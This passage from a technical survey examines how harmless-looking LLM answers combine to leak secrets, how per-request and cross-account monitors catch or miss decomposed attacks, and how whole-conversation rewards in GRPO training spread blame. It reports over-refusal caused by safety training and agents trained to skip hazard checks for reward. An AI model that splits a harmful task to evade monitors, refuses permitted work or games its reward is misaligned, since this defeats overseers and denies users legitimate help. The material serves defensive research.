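The leakage formula scores a conversation that has already happened. To guarantee safety in advance, Glukhov and colleagues define expected leakage, the leakage averaged over the answers the model might give and summed over the forbidden conclusions. A system meets the limit ε for k answers if its expected leakage is at most ε for every possible set of k questions and every asker whose prior beliefs belong to a specified collection.

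There are far too many sets of questions to check, so they prove a composition theorem that starts from single answers. If no single answer has an expected leakage above ε, then

expected leakage of k answers ≤ k × ε + dependence

The dependence term measures how much information each answer shares with the earlier ones once the truth is known. It is zero if the truth completely determines the answers, or if any remaining randomness in one answer is independent of the others.

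The theorem limits the average leakage across conversations, so a single conversation can exceed the limit, as the reviewer's does. In that conversation, one fact has a weighted leakage of 0.03 bits, and three times that is 0.10, yet the three facts together leak 9.97. The dependence term doesn't account for the difference, because the reviewer's identity determines all three facts and the term is therefore zero. To find the average, note that to the asker, any of the 1,000 members could at first be the reviewer. For a member called Ana, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the first answer gives her district, which would leak 0.033 bits about her, for an average of 0.0033 bits. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three answers fit her, which would leak 9.97 bits, for an average of 0.00997. That is three times as much, which the theorem allows. Adding up over all 1,000 members gives 3.32 bits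 for one fact and 9.97 for three.

Averaging therefore cancels the weighting, so expected leakage rises by the same amount with each fact, like the plain log ratio, even though the weighted score of an actual conversation jumps at the end. A trainer who saw 0.03 for one answer would be badly mistaken to conclude that a hundred such answers would be safe.

The dependence term covers answers that look harmless under any test that examines them one at a time. Suppose a model picks a random number from 0 to 999 and adds it to the reviewer's membership number, starting again from 0 after 999. One answer gives the random number and another gives the total. Each answer alone has an expected leakage of zero, but together they reveal the membership number, so all 9.97 bits come from the dependence term.

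Research on multi-agent systems has found the same weakness in separate checks. In the tests in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each agent held a harmless table, such as one linking ID numbers to names or one linking them to products, and only a combination of the tables revealed anything sensitive. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that individually safe outputs could together reveal sensitive attributes. A survey, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), concludes that controls on single steps are less effective against disclosure by combination than against any other kind of disclosure it covers.

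The composition theorem gives an upper limit that can be too high when answers overlap. If every occupation in the club went with exactly one employer, the limit for all four facts would still be 4 × 3.32 = 13.29 bits, although finding one name among 1,000 takes only 9.97. A budget that counted every answer in full would then run out before the asker had learned as much as the budget allowed.

### The cost to honest users

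Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a limit on leakage restricts what honest users can learn. Suppose an honest user wants the answer to some question of their own. The expected information that they gain from one reply is at most

ε + (what the user would still not know if told the forbidden answer) + (what the reply reveals about permitted conclusions)

The theorem uses the smallest combined value of the two bracketed terms across every forbidden question and every asker in the collection. The limit is high when the user's question has little to do with any forbidden one, but only slightly above ε when a forbidden answer would settle the user's question.

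Someone studying where the club's reviewers live might innocently ask for the reviewer's district. Anyone who has the membership list and knows the reviewer's name also knows the district, so the first bracketed term is zero. The second is zero too, because every possible name is forbidden. The researcher can therefore learn at most ε bits, but learning the district takes 3.32 bits. With ε set at 1 bit, the model cannot answer in full. The limit is much looser for a user who asks whether the review was favourable, because the reviewer's name doesn't determine that.

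Withholding answers at random is one defence that meets the limit. The system gives the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where t is the limit ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single answer. For a limit of 1 bit on the district, t is 1/3.32, or about 30%. Glukhov and colleagues show that the system then keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness, assuming that blanks are worthless to honest users. To hold three answers to 1 bit in total, the system could answer only about 10% of the time. A blank reveals nothing because the decision to withhold doesn't depend on the true answer, unlike the refusal in Nissim's example.

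*SNEAK* (2026) scored messages written by language models on how useful they were and how much they leaked about a secret. Several models scored close to the maximum for usefulness but leaked heavily, and none consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. These scores reflect the models' current skill, so they don't show how much of the trade-off between usefulness and leakage is unavoidable.

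### What a trainer would need to know

The calculation needs a list of forbidden conclusions. For the reviewer, this is the membership list, and for a multiple-choice test, it is the correct option. For a dangerous skill, nobody can write down every text that would convey it. *LLM Censorship* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows that judging whether a text's meaning is permissible can be undecidable, meaning no program can decide every case correctly. A trainer could make the list broad to be safe, but the limit on usefulness depends on the worst case in the list, so adding to it can never loosen that limit and may tighten it.

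The asker's prior beliefs are harder still to account for. Shmatikov gives an example with four secret values, x, y, z and w. The asker learns that x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the values can be any numbers, these equations have many solutions. But an asker who already knows that each value is either 0 or 1 can work out from the same answers that x and y are 0 and that z and w are 1.

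Dwork makes a deeper objection to measuring privacy by changes in belief. Suppose someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives that average then reveals Turing's height, even if he isn't in it. Almost any useful fact could reveal something private to someone with the right clue. Beliefs can also change a lot without harm, as when someone who thought everyone had two left feet learns otherwise. Differential privacy avoids both problems by measuring how much one person's record affects the output, rather than how much the asker learns.

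Glukhov and colleagues count only forbidden conclusions, which avoids the second difficulty but not the first. Their guarantee covers a specified collection of prior beliefs. If the collection includes the beliefs of people with clues like the one about Turing, nearly every answer is dangerous, and if it leaves them out, the guarantee doesn't apply to those people. This resembles Pozen's complaint that almost any record might belong to some mosaic. *Statistical Privacy* (2025), a study of database queries, restricts the prior distributions it considers for a similar reason. It describes a precise analysis as looking "hopeless" if the distribution can be arbitrarily complex.

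Maximal leakage, a worst-case measure of how much an output improves someone's chance of guessing a secret, requires less information about the asker. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), which applies it to the examples that people put in a language model's prompt, notes that the prior affects this measure only through what it rules out. A trainer would then not need to know how likely an asker thought each candidate was, but would still need to know which candidates the asker has ruled out. The asker who read the newspaper, for example, has ruled out 990 of the 1,000 names.

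The composition theorem also assumes that the system handles each answer without reference to earlier conversations. But a real asker can use what they learn from one answer to choose the next question. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) explains that, in this case, a small leakage measured separately for the second answer does not limit how much that answer leaks to someone who has seen the first. *The Price of Choosing Examples* gives an example using a related measure, max-information. The first output scores 1 bit and the second scores at most 1.42 bits for any fixed first output, but the pair scores 3 bits.

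*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* deals with this by keeping a running estimate of the asker's beliefs. After each output, the system updates the estimate and adds enough noise to the next output to keep its leakage, given everything so far, within that step's budget. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses the same approach for text that a model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The total expected leakage is then at most the sum of the step budgets, even if the asker adapts to earlier outputs. Like differential privacy, the method relies on noise, which is awkward when the answer is a plain fact about one person.

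*Trident* (2026) keeps a budget without adding noise. It protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, not from curious users, but the accounting is similar. An administrator sets the budgets before the task begins. The planning component sees only answers from fixed lists, such as yes or no, and each answer uses up some of the budget. Because the limit comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, it holds even when later questions depend on earlier answers. The planning component can't see free text, since nobody can list its possible values in advance. A chatbot's answers are mostly free text, so the method would not suit ordinary conversation.

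Tracking the asker's beliefs seems to fit the reviewer's problem best, because how much the occupation is judged to give away would depend on whether the asker already had the district and birth year. But the running estimate of those beliefs is correct only if it starts from the asker's actual prior beliefs and includes every answer that has reached them. A system that cannot link one person's accounts will miss some of those answers.

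## Detecting harm spread over many requests

Nobody can assign blame for a combination of answers without first noticing the combination. Most safety monitors, the programs that check a model's traffic for misuse, look at one request or one conversation at a time, so they miss harm that is spread more widely. Researchers have therefore extended monitoring from single requests to whole conversations, then to everything one account has asked, and finally to many accounts. Broader monitoring catches more misuse but also puts more honest people's requests under review.

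How well a monitor works depends on its recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Monitors usually give each case a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Reading the whole conversation

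*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 question-answering, image-generation and agent tasks. Each task has a version split into requests that look harmless. Attacks using the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

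The paper concludes that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy". Its defence is a sequential monitor, which judges each new request together with the earlier ones. A small language model with a carefully written prompt did this with a 93% success rate. It beat stronger alternatives such as OpenAI's o3-mini while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half.

That conclusion depends on how one scores the monitor. Pramod and colleagues point out that DecomposedHarm gives credit for any flag at or before the request that makes the harm achievable, so a monitor could flag far too early and still score well. They turned the dataset's agent tasks into full transcripts and, in each harmful one, marked the window from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the action that completes the aim. They then compared monitors at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

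| What the monitor does | Recall | First flag falls inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts quotations from the conversation and scores those | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps a monitor recognise that something is wrong, but doesn't reliably help it identify where. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The 17% is slightly too low, because that monitor often flagged the user's message just before the window opened. The other figures are somewhat too high, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold for each column using the same data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of well-timed flags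 fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Timing matters for blame because a trainer looking for one answer to penalise would naturally choose the one where the monitor raised the alarm. Even the labels for where each window opens are uncertain. Language models assigned them, and when two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. In the anonymous reviewer case, there may be no such message, because none of the three answers commits the model to anything harmful.

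### Following an account

A monitor that follows an account needs test cases in which the account's earlier answers really contributed to the harm. If an attacker could have done the task with a free model at home, the answers added nothing and there is little to blame them for. Brown and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by building Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a procedure that generates questions and keeps only those meeting three criteria:

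- A weak model without safeguards does no better than guessing.
- A strong model with safeguards refuses to answer.
- A strong model without safeguards can answer.

The weak model's failure means that any success must come from the strong model's help. The refusal shows that the developer considers the question harmful, and the last criterion removes questions that nobody could answer. Brown and colleagues call the help misuse uplift and define it for a set of tasks T as

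uplift(T) = success rate of the attack on T − success rate of the weak model alone on T

About 1% of the generated questions survived, leaving 50 in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly, mostly because it refused. A weak model that could put harmless-looking questions to GPT-5 got 51% right. GPT-5's help accounts for only part of the gap between those figures, because the weak model could already get some right by guessing. On permitted questions, which the strong model would answer directly, dividing the task lowered accuracy, so the gain on forbidden ones probably didn't come from the extra computation.

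Uplift is a kind of counterfactual credit for all the strong model's answers together, and it doesn't divide the credit among them.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could tell if a request was derived from a forbidden question or a permitted one. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a small model built for safety checks, scored 0.60 on single requests and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

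For the account-level version, the monitor selected up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history of 10 to 400, and a language model judged them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The history seems to help mainly when the model can work out how the requests fit together. Even then, the monitor made many more mistakes when harmful requests were a small part of the history.

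A detector that keeps only the most suspicious requests can miss an attack whose pieces all look harmless. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter later. Their detector uses a checklist instead. Experts break each type of attack into the components it needs, and a language model reads the assistant's answers in each session and ticks the components they supplied. The detector combines the ticks from all of an account's sessions and raises an alarm when they reach a chosen fraction of the components for any attack.

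On 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. Keeping the 20 most suspicious messages from the account's history caught 72.0%, and the checklist caught 75.0%. The checklist added only three percentage points, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions.

About 95% of each of the three detectors' alarms were correct, but the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use. The figure would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. The study also covered only two kinds of harm, and the checklist can't detect an attack that no expert has broken down beforehand. In the reviewer example, an expert would have had to list the district, birth year and occupation as a dangerous set before anyone asked about them. In the variant with the employer, the list would also have to treat the occupation and the employer as substitutes.

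### Looking across accounts

Both account-level methods assume that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption and grouped requests by content. Their monitor handles each new request in four stages:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
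2. The system converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this with the centre of each existing group. The request joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. The group stores the request with its score, discarding duplicates and ranking the rest by suspicion.
4. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the group has gathered enough suspicion from several sessions, a language model reads the new request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the new request.

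Grouping is fast because the system compares each request with a limited number of group centres rather than with every earlier conversation. The last stage is slow but rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding cyberattacks in a stream of ordinary coding and web conversations. The attacks were security exercises, which the test policy forbade so they could stand in for real misuse. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if it contained a refusal. The table's last column shows the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of harmless conversations per harmful one.

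| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmless conversations interrupted per harmful one present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 0.27 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 0.24–0.31 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 1.5 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 1.5 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 9.0 |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% | 4.3 |

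When harmless traffic outnumbered attack traffic a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, against 55% for the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate. The table shows that both monitors perform worse as harmless traffic grows. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage also narrows, but this is not clear from the table, where the gain is 11 percentage points at a hundred to one and between 6 and 12 at ten to one, with different false-positive rates.

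The lower rows show that raising the stateful monitor's recall from 65.8% to 85.0% nearly tripled the number of honest conversations it interrupted. To reach the same recall, the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many as the stateful one. If misuse is much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, as it may well be on a large public service, the figures in the last column get proportionally worse even if the rates stay the same.

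The monitor from Brown and colleagues helps when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence to group, and when the provider can filter traffic so that harmless conversations don't swamp the harmful ones. They say it doesn't solve the problem, and a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Another limit is that the monitor would probably miss the reviewer's case. Requests for somebody's district, birth year and occupation would probably each score close to zero in the first stage. The monitor might group the three together, but their combined score would still be too low to trigger a review. It can add up faint signs of harm, but requests that are harmful only in combination may not show any.

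In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to group requests by purpose instead. They trained one encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their topics have little in common. This risks grouping requests from honest people who share an interest, so a second encoder, without this training, checks whether the requests merely share a topic. The system uses no information about who sent a request. It recognised more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

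This is far better than the rates in the table, but the tests aren't comparable, and the choice of harmless requests matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues later tested ten policies, including TwinGate, using honest requests for the same functions that attackers needed. None of the policies stopped the attacks without refusing more than 1% of those honest requests.

Companies also report misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign run through Claude against roughly thirty targets, and how the company banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. Such reports include only the misuse a company noticed, so they don't show how much its monitors miss.

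### Honest users in the wrong group

Suppose three strangers each ask for one fact about the reviewer, and a monitor groups their requests. If the model that checks the group flags it as someone's attempt to identify the reviewer, it refuses the third request, even though the third stranger did the same thing as the other two. Like the completing-piece rule in secrecy law, the monitor puts the burden on whoever asks last.

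People whose ordinary work resembles misuse are the most exposed to false alarms. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the instructions for their reviewing model that the test policy may block legitimate defensive security work. During two months of trials by people trying to defeat the monitor, the team also found that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory too long and cause many false alarms, so they changed how the monitor stores and selects evidence to reduce them. Mistakes do more harm when the penalty applies to a person rather than a request. In the account-level design from 2025, a flagged user loses access to all further answers.

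Monitors also flag conversations in which no harm was done. Pramod and colleagues made copies of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. A provider relying on these flags would investigate users who had received nothing harmful, and a trainer relying on them would penalise the model for refusing correctly.

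Looking for harm across many conversations also requires more surveillance. The online monitor keeps excerpts from suspicious conversations and may use one person's words to judge another person's request. Linking accounts reliably would require even more personal data. Isak and Dressman suggest investigating payment details, device fingerprints and internet addresses, and Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that providers might want stronger identity or payment checks. TwinGate avoids identifying people, but it still has to compare each request with a record of earlier traffic.

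Stored requests can also reveal private information when combined. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, a clinic and a type of leave from work may reveal an illness without mentioning it in any single question. A provider that keeps those questions together to catch attackers creates a record that could harm the user if it leaked. Storing requests for less time would reduce this risk but make slow attacks harder to detect.

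### From a group verdict to individual blame

When the online monitor reviews a group of requests, the reviewing model returns a harm score and a decision to allow or refuse, both for the group as a whole. The stored suspicion scores are a poor basis for dividing the blame among the requests, because they measure how bad each one appeared in its own conversation. If three harmless-looking requests do harm only together, those scores contain almost no information about what each contributed.

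The verdict also doesn't establish that every request in the group contributed to the harm. The monitor groups requests by similarity, whereas a minimal unsafe set depends on what the answers make possible together. A question about the reviewer's favourite restaurant might join the group because it concerns the same person, even if the answer doesn't help identify them. An answer that completes the identification might be missing because it came up in a conversation about something else.

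The checklist in *Magnet* comes closer to assigning blame. Its verdict has the form "k of n components", and a provider can trace each component to the sessions that supplied it. Answers that are irrelevant or repeat a component add no ticks. For the reviewer, the district, birth year and occupation would get one tick each, whatever order they came in. That is sensible here because the three facts are interchangeable.

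It would be less sensible if one fact narrowed the list far more than the others, since a tick records only that a component is present. The alarm may also come before any harm is possible. A detector that requires two thirds of the components will flag an account that has only the district and birth year, which leave ten candidates. An early alarm is useful for prevention, but a trainer would be blaming two answers for an identification that hasn't happened and may never happen.

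A trainer who can't tell how much each answer in a group contributed to the harm can still give them all the same penalty, just as an outcome-level reward gives every answer in a conversation the same score.

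## One reward for the whole conversation

With an outcome-level reward, a judge only has to decide how a whole conversation turned out. The judge can be a person, a language model or a monitor that looks for combined harm.

### From one score to every answer

A common way to train a model on such a reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round goes as follows:

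1. The trainer picks a starting point, such as a simulated asker's first message, and runs several separate conversations from it. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The judge scores each conversation after it ends.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each conversation's score.
4. The result becomes the advantage of every token the model wrote in that conversation.

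For conversation i in a group of G conversations, where R is the score, the advantage is

A_i = R_i − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G

The group's average serves as the baseline, so the trainer doesn't need a second model to estimate one.

Suppose a group has four conversations about the anonymous reviewer. One identifies the reviewer and scores −1, and the other three score 0, so the average is −0.25. Subtracting the average gives every answer in the first conversation −0.75, including the greeting and any help with unrelated matters. Every answer in the other three gets +0.25, including any refusal that protected nobody.

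Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *RAGEN*, a study of training agents over several turns. The standard deviation here is 0.43, so the advantages become −1.73 and +0.58. In this version a harsher penalty has no effect, because scoring the first conversation −100 instead of −1 gives the same advantages.

### What the single score gets right

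The judge scores the whole conversation because the harm, revealing the reviewer's name, comes from the answers combined. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies the same reasoning to deception, which can build up over several messages. Its reward, given after the dialogue ends, combines success at the task, such as a negotiation, with a penalty for deceiving the other party.

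The judge still has to consider what the answers reveal together. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to withstand multi-turn jailbreaks and scores only the final answer, on the grounds that the earlier turns are innocuous and scoring them separately would mostly reward easy work. This suits a jailbreak, where the last answer is the harmful one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of whole agent runs, bases the safety label on the worst unsafe episode. A judge who followed either rule would pass the reviewer's conversation, because none of its answers is unsafe on its own.

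Averaging over many conversations, however, gradually separates the answers that mattered from those that didn't, so nobody has to guess. Suppose the asker always requests the three facts and the reviewer's favourite restaurant, which doesn't help identify anyone. The model answers each question 63% of the time, independently of the others, so it gives all three facts in a quarter of conversations. The restaurant answer is equally common in harmful and harmless conversations, so its advantage averages zero. When the model gives the district, the chance of identification rises to 40%, so that answer's average advantage is 0.4 × (−0.75) + 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15. The same calculation works for the variant where the asker also requests the employer.

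| Answer | Average advantage, three facts | Average advantage, employer added |
|---|---|---|
| District | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Birth year | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Occupation | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Employer | – | −0.05 |
| Favourite restaurant | 0 | 0 |

The occupation and the employer get less blame in the variant because either can replace the other. So even the crudest way of assigning the score handles both bystanders and substitutes sensibly in the long run, but getting there can take a long time.

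### Blame for bystanders

A greeting that is identical in all four conversations gets −0.75 once and +0.25 three times, which adds up to zero. But if the restaurant answer appears only in the harmful conversation, nothing offsets its −0.75. In the example above, the model has to give that answer in about 35 conversations before its average is unlikely to fall to the district's −0.15 by chance.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, measured something similar in models that answer questions with a search engine. They counted the first search in a failed run as correct if it found the same documents as a successful run. By training step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a correct search, and GRPO penalised those searches along with the mistakes that followed. Rewards from successful runs should have counteracted this, but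 the probability of the first action fell, slowly at first and then sharply after step 120, until the model began to produce nonsense.

One reason is that a language model doesn't store each answer separately, so penalising one text also lowers the probability of similar ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already found that penalising wrong solutions in single-turn mathematics could make correct ones less likely. Deng and colleagues also blame the search results, which are unlike the model's own writing and make its next words less certain.

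They reduced the problem without scoring individual turns by adding a term to the training objective that resists falls in an action's probability and acts only on the tokens responsible. Compared with plain GRPO, average performance across seven question-answering tests rose by 45.2% in relative terms for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. All of this evidence comes from ordinary search tasks. The formula implies that safety training also penalises answers that didn't contribute to the harm, but any estimate of how much this damages a chatbot's harmless answers is an inference.

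### Refusing too much

Penalising bystander answers may turn them into refusals, and the reward in the example makes this worse because it doesn't favour more helpful models. A model that refuses every question scores 0, the same as one that answers everything except the occupation. A trainer has to add a reward for helpfulness or a penalty for needless refusal.

Refusals can also spread to harmless prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models given single-turn safety training came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The models' internal representations of these prompts stayed very similar to those of harmful prompts throughout training, so an update aimed at one kind also affected the other. An undeserved penalty on a bystander answer would presumably spread to similar prompts in the same way.

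*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. Its agents received one reward for each whole run. The agent made four attempts at each task, and a language model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one. Each attempt's main score came from its wins and ties, and the trainers added a reward for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns. They then tested four models on harmful tasks and harmless counterparts from a separate benchmark.

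| Model | Harmless tasks refused, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% |
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 39% | 98% → 98% |

Over-refusal rose in three models but fell by more than half in Phi-4, which had refused harmless tasks most often. Phi-4 probably improved because the judge could prefer an attempt that completed a harmless task to one that refused it. Each row describes a single training run, and six repeats with Qwen2.5-7B gave refusal rates on harmful tasks from 75% to 94%, so changes of a few points mean little.

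These results rule out the claim that one reward for a whole run always produces over-refusal. They don't show how much of the increase in the other models came from blaming bystanders, because the experiment didn't include a comparison that divided the same judge's verdict among the steps.

Over-refusal can also rise without a conversation-level reward. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made models more resistant to multi-turn attacks by training them on 400 single requests, each paired with a safe and a rejected response. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from about 60% to 27%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a gentler setting, attacks succeeded 31% of the time and the model refused 12.2% of safe prompts. Making a model more cautious therefore seems to cause some over-refusal, whatever the method. That uniform blame causes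 part of the over-refusal remains an inference.

### Long conversations

The update gets noisier as the conversation gets longer, because every turn adds its own random variation and the same score multiplies all of it. Zhang puts the total variance of the update at roughly T × Var(R) for T turns, where Var(R) is the variance of the score. If only one turn matters, its contribution stays the same size while the other turns add noise. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is about 100 times worse than with a single turn. That is a ratio of variances, and in standard deviations the factor is about 10. The estimate comes from a simplified calculation, not from safety training.

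Long conversations can also have too much influence on training. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) splits each agent run into one training example per step, which would give longer runs more influence on the model, so it divides each run's credit among its steps. Without such a correction, a harmful conversation padded with small talk would change the model more than a short one that did the same harm.

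*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) examined what models learn from rewards given for a whole run. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, then put the trained and untrained models in identical situations partway through a task. They sampled 16 actions from each model and compared the average quality. In a coding task, they measured quality by the share of tests the code passed. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice, they could calculate each move's exact value.

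The trained model completed more tasks, but its individual steps were better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the game situations. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of a step fell by 0.097. The trained model was better mainly at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in 67.3% of the coding situations and 65.7% of the game situations.

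Mistakes can do more damage when there is little time to recover. With a quarter of the usual turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of coding problems within eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the untrained one. With all the turns, the trained model solved 59.0% and the untrained one 48.3%.

Both of the following points about safety are inferences. The ability to repair mistakes may be what this case requires while the reviewer's name is still hidden, since withholding the last fact still protects the reviewer. It doesn't help once the name is out, because a model can't take back a fact it has revealed.

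It is also unclear how much of the pattern uniform credit caused. Zhu and colleagues found that exact step-by-step rewards helped in FrozenLake when turns were scarce. But in a test of tool use, two methods with finer credit did about as well as GRPO.

### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on whole-run rewards often improved and then collapsed. They used small models in three simple games and a simulated online shop, with eight starting points per round and 16 runs from each. In a betting game, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about which option might pay more, but later it repeated the same phrases and choices, a pattern the researchers called the echo trap. The scores of runs from the same starting point often became nearly identical well before performance fell. In one experiment with the game FrozenLake, the spread of these scores dropped at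 step 40 and the average score collapsed at step 90.

Zhang attributes the echo trap to uniform credit, which gives the model too little information to tell productive actions from redundant ones, but the experiments don't establish this. The betting game has only one turn, so there were no separate turns to tell apart. Collapse also occurred under PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, though later than under GRPO in two of the games. In FrozenLake, dropping the half of the starting points with the least varied scores prevented collapse under PPO, which suggests that too little variation is at least part of the cause.

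*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains why variation matters. When all the runs in a group score about the same, the reward has little effect on the model. But training objectives usually include other terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and its outputs varied, and these still apply at full strength. The model's reasoning can then turn into templates that look varied but have little to do with the question.

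The overall score can hide such a decline. *EvoTrainer* (2026) reports an experiment with coding agents in which the validation score rose from 29.71 to 33.28 while the average number of turns doubled to 76 and degenerate runs, including long ones that achieved nothing, rose from 23 to 194.

All these experiments used ordinary tasks. A comparable failure in safety training might be a model that gives the same stock refusal to every question, but this is speculation. A trainer could check for it by reading the refusals as well as counting the harmful conversations.

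### Rare and late harm

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 identifies the reviewer. With groups of 16, more than 98% of groups contain no harmful conversation. Every score in those groups is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the harm penalty. Agarwal and colleagues compared attempts in pairs partly for this reason, since a judge can often rank two attempts that would get the same label. In the reviewer example, a graded score such as leakage would also distinguish a conversation that leaves ten candidates from one that leaves a hundred.

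In safety training itself, whole-run rewards have failed most clearly when harm is rare. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,295 harmless office tasks in which acting directly usually works, but a hidden hazard, present in 12.4% of episodes on average, makes it disastrous. An agent can check first, but this slightly reduces its reward. The table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm.

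| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with penalties 8 times larger | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 56.9 |

Training with GRPO made all three models less safe. In groups where nothing went wrong, the runs that skipped the check scored slightly higher, so the models learned to skip it. Larger penalties barely helped because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. TAP, the researchers' alternative, gives the worst runs in a group much more weight.

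Part of this failure comes from the reward, not from how GRPO spreads it, since acting directly earned more on average. The harm also came from individual actions, so the experiment doesn't test combined harm. TAP might not help much there. In the group of four conversations about the reviewer, the three harmless ones have equal scores, and TAP would only enlarge the advantages, to about −2.9 and +1.0.

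A late score is less of a problem in itself, because GRPO applies a score from the last turn to the first answer at full strength. Stopping training conversations before the harm appears is a bigger problem. *RAGEN* cut conversations off after five turns, which is shorter than the typical harmful sequence in the misuse benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. A limit on total length can also distort behaviour. *ShallowDefend* reports that a model with one length limit for the whole conversation learned to write long replies to the easy early turns, which left its replies to the later, harder turns cut short or missing. The remedy was a separate limit for each reply.

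### Pieces from separate conversations

Suppose one person uses three accounts to ask for the three facts, one from each, so that each conversation scores 0. If the other conversations in each group also score 0, every advantage is zero and training does nothing to reduce the harm. This follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on evidence from ordinary tasks.

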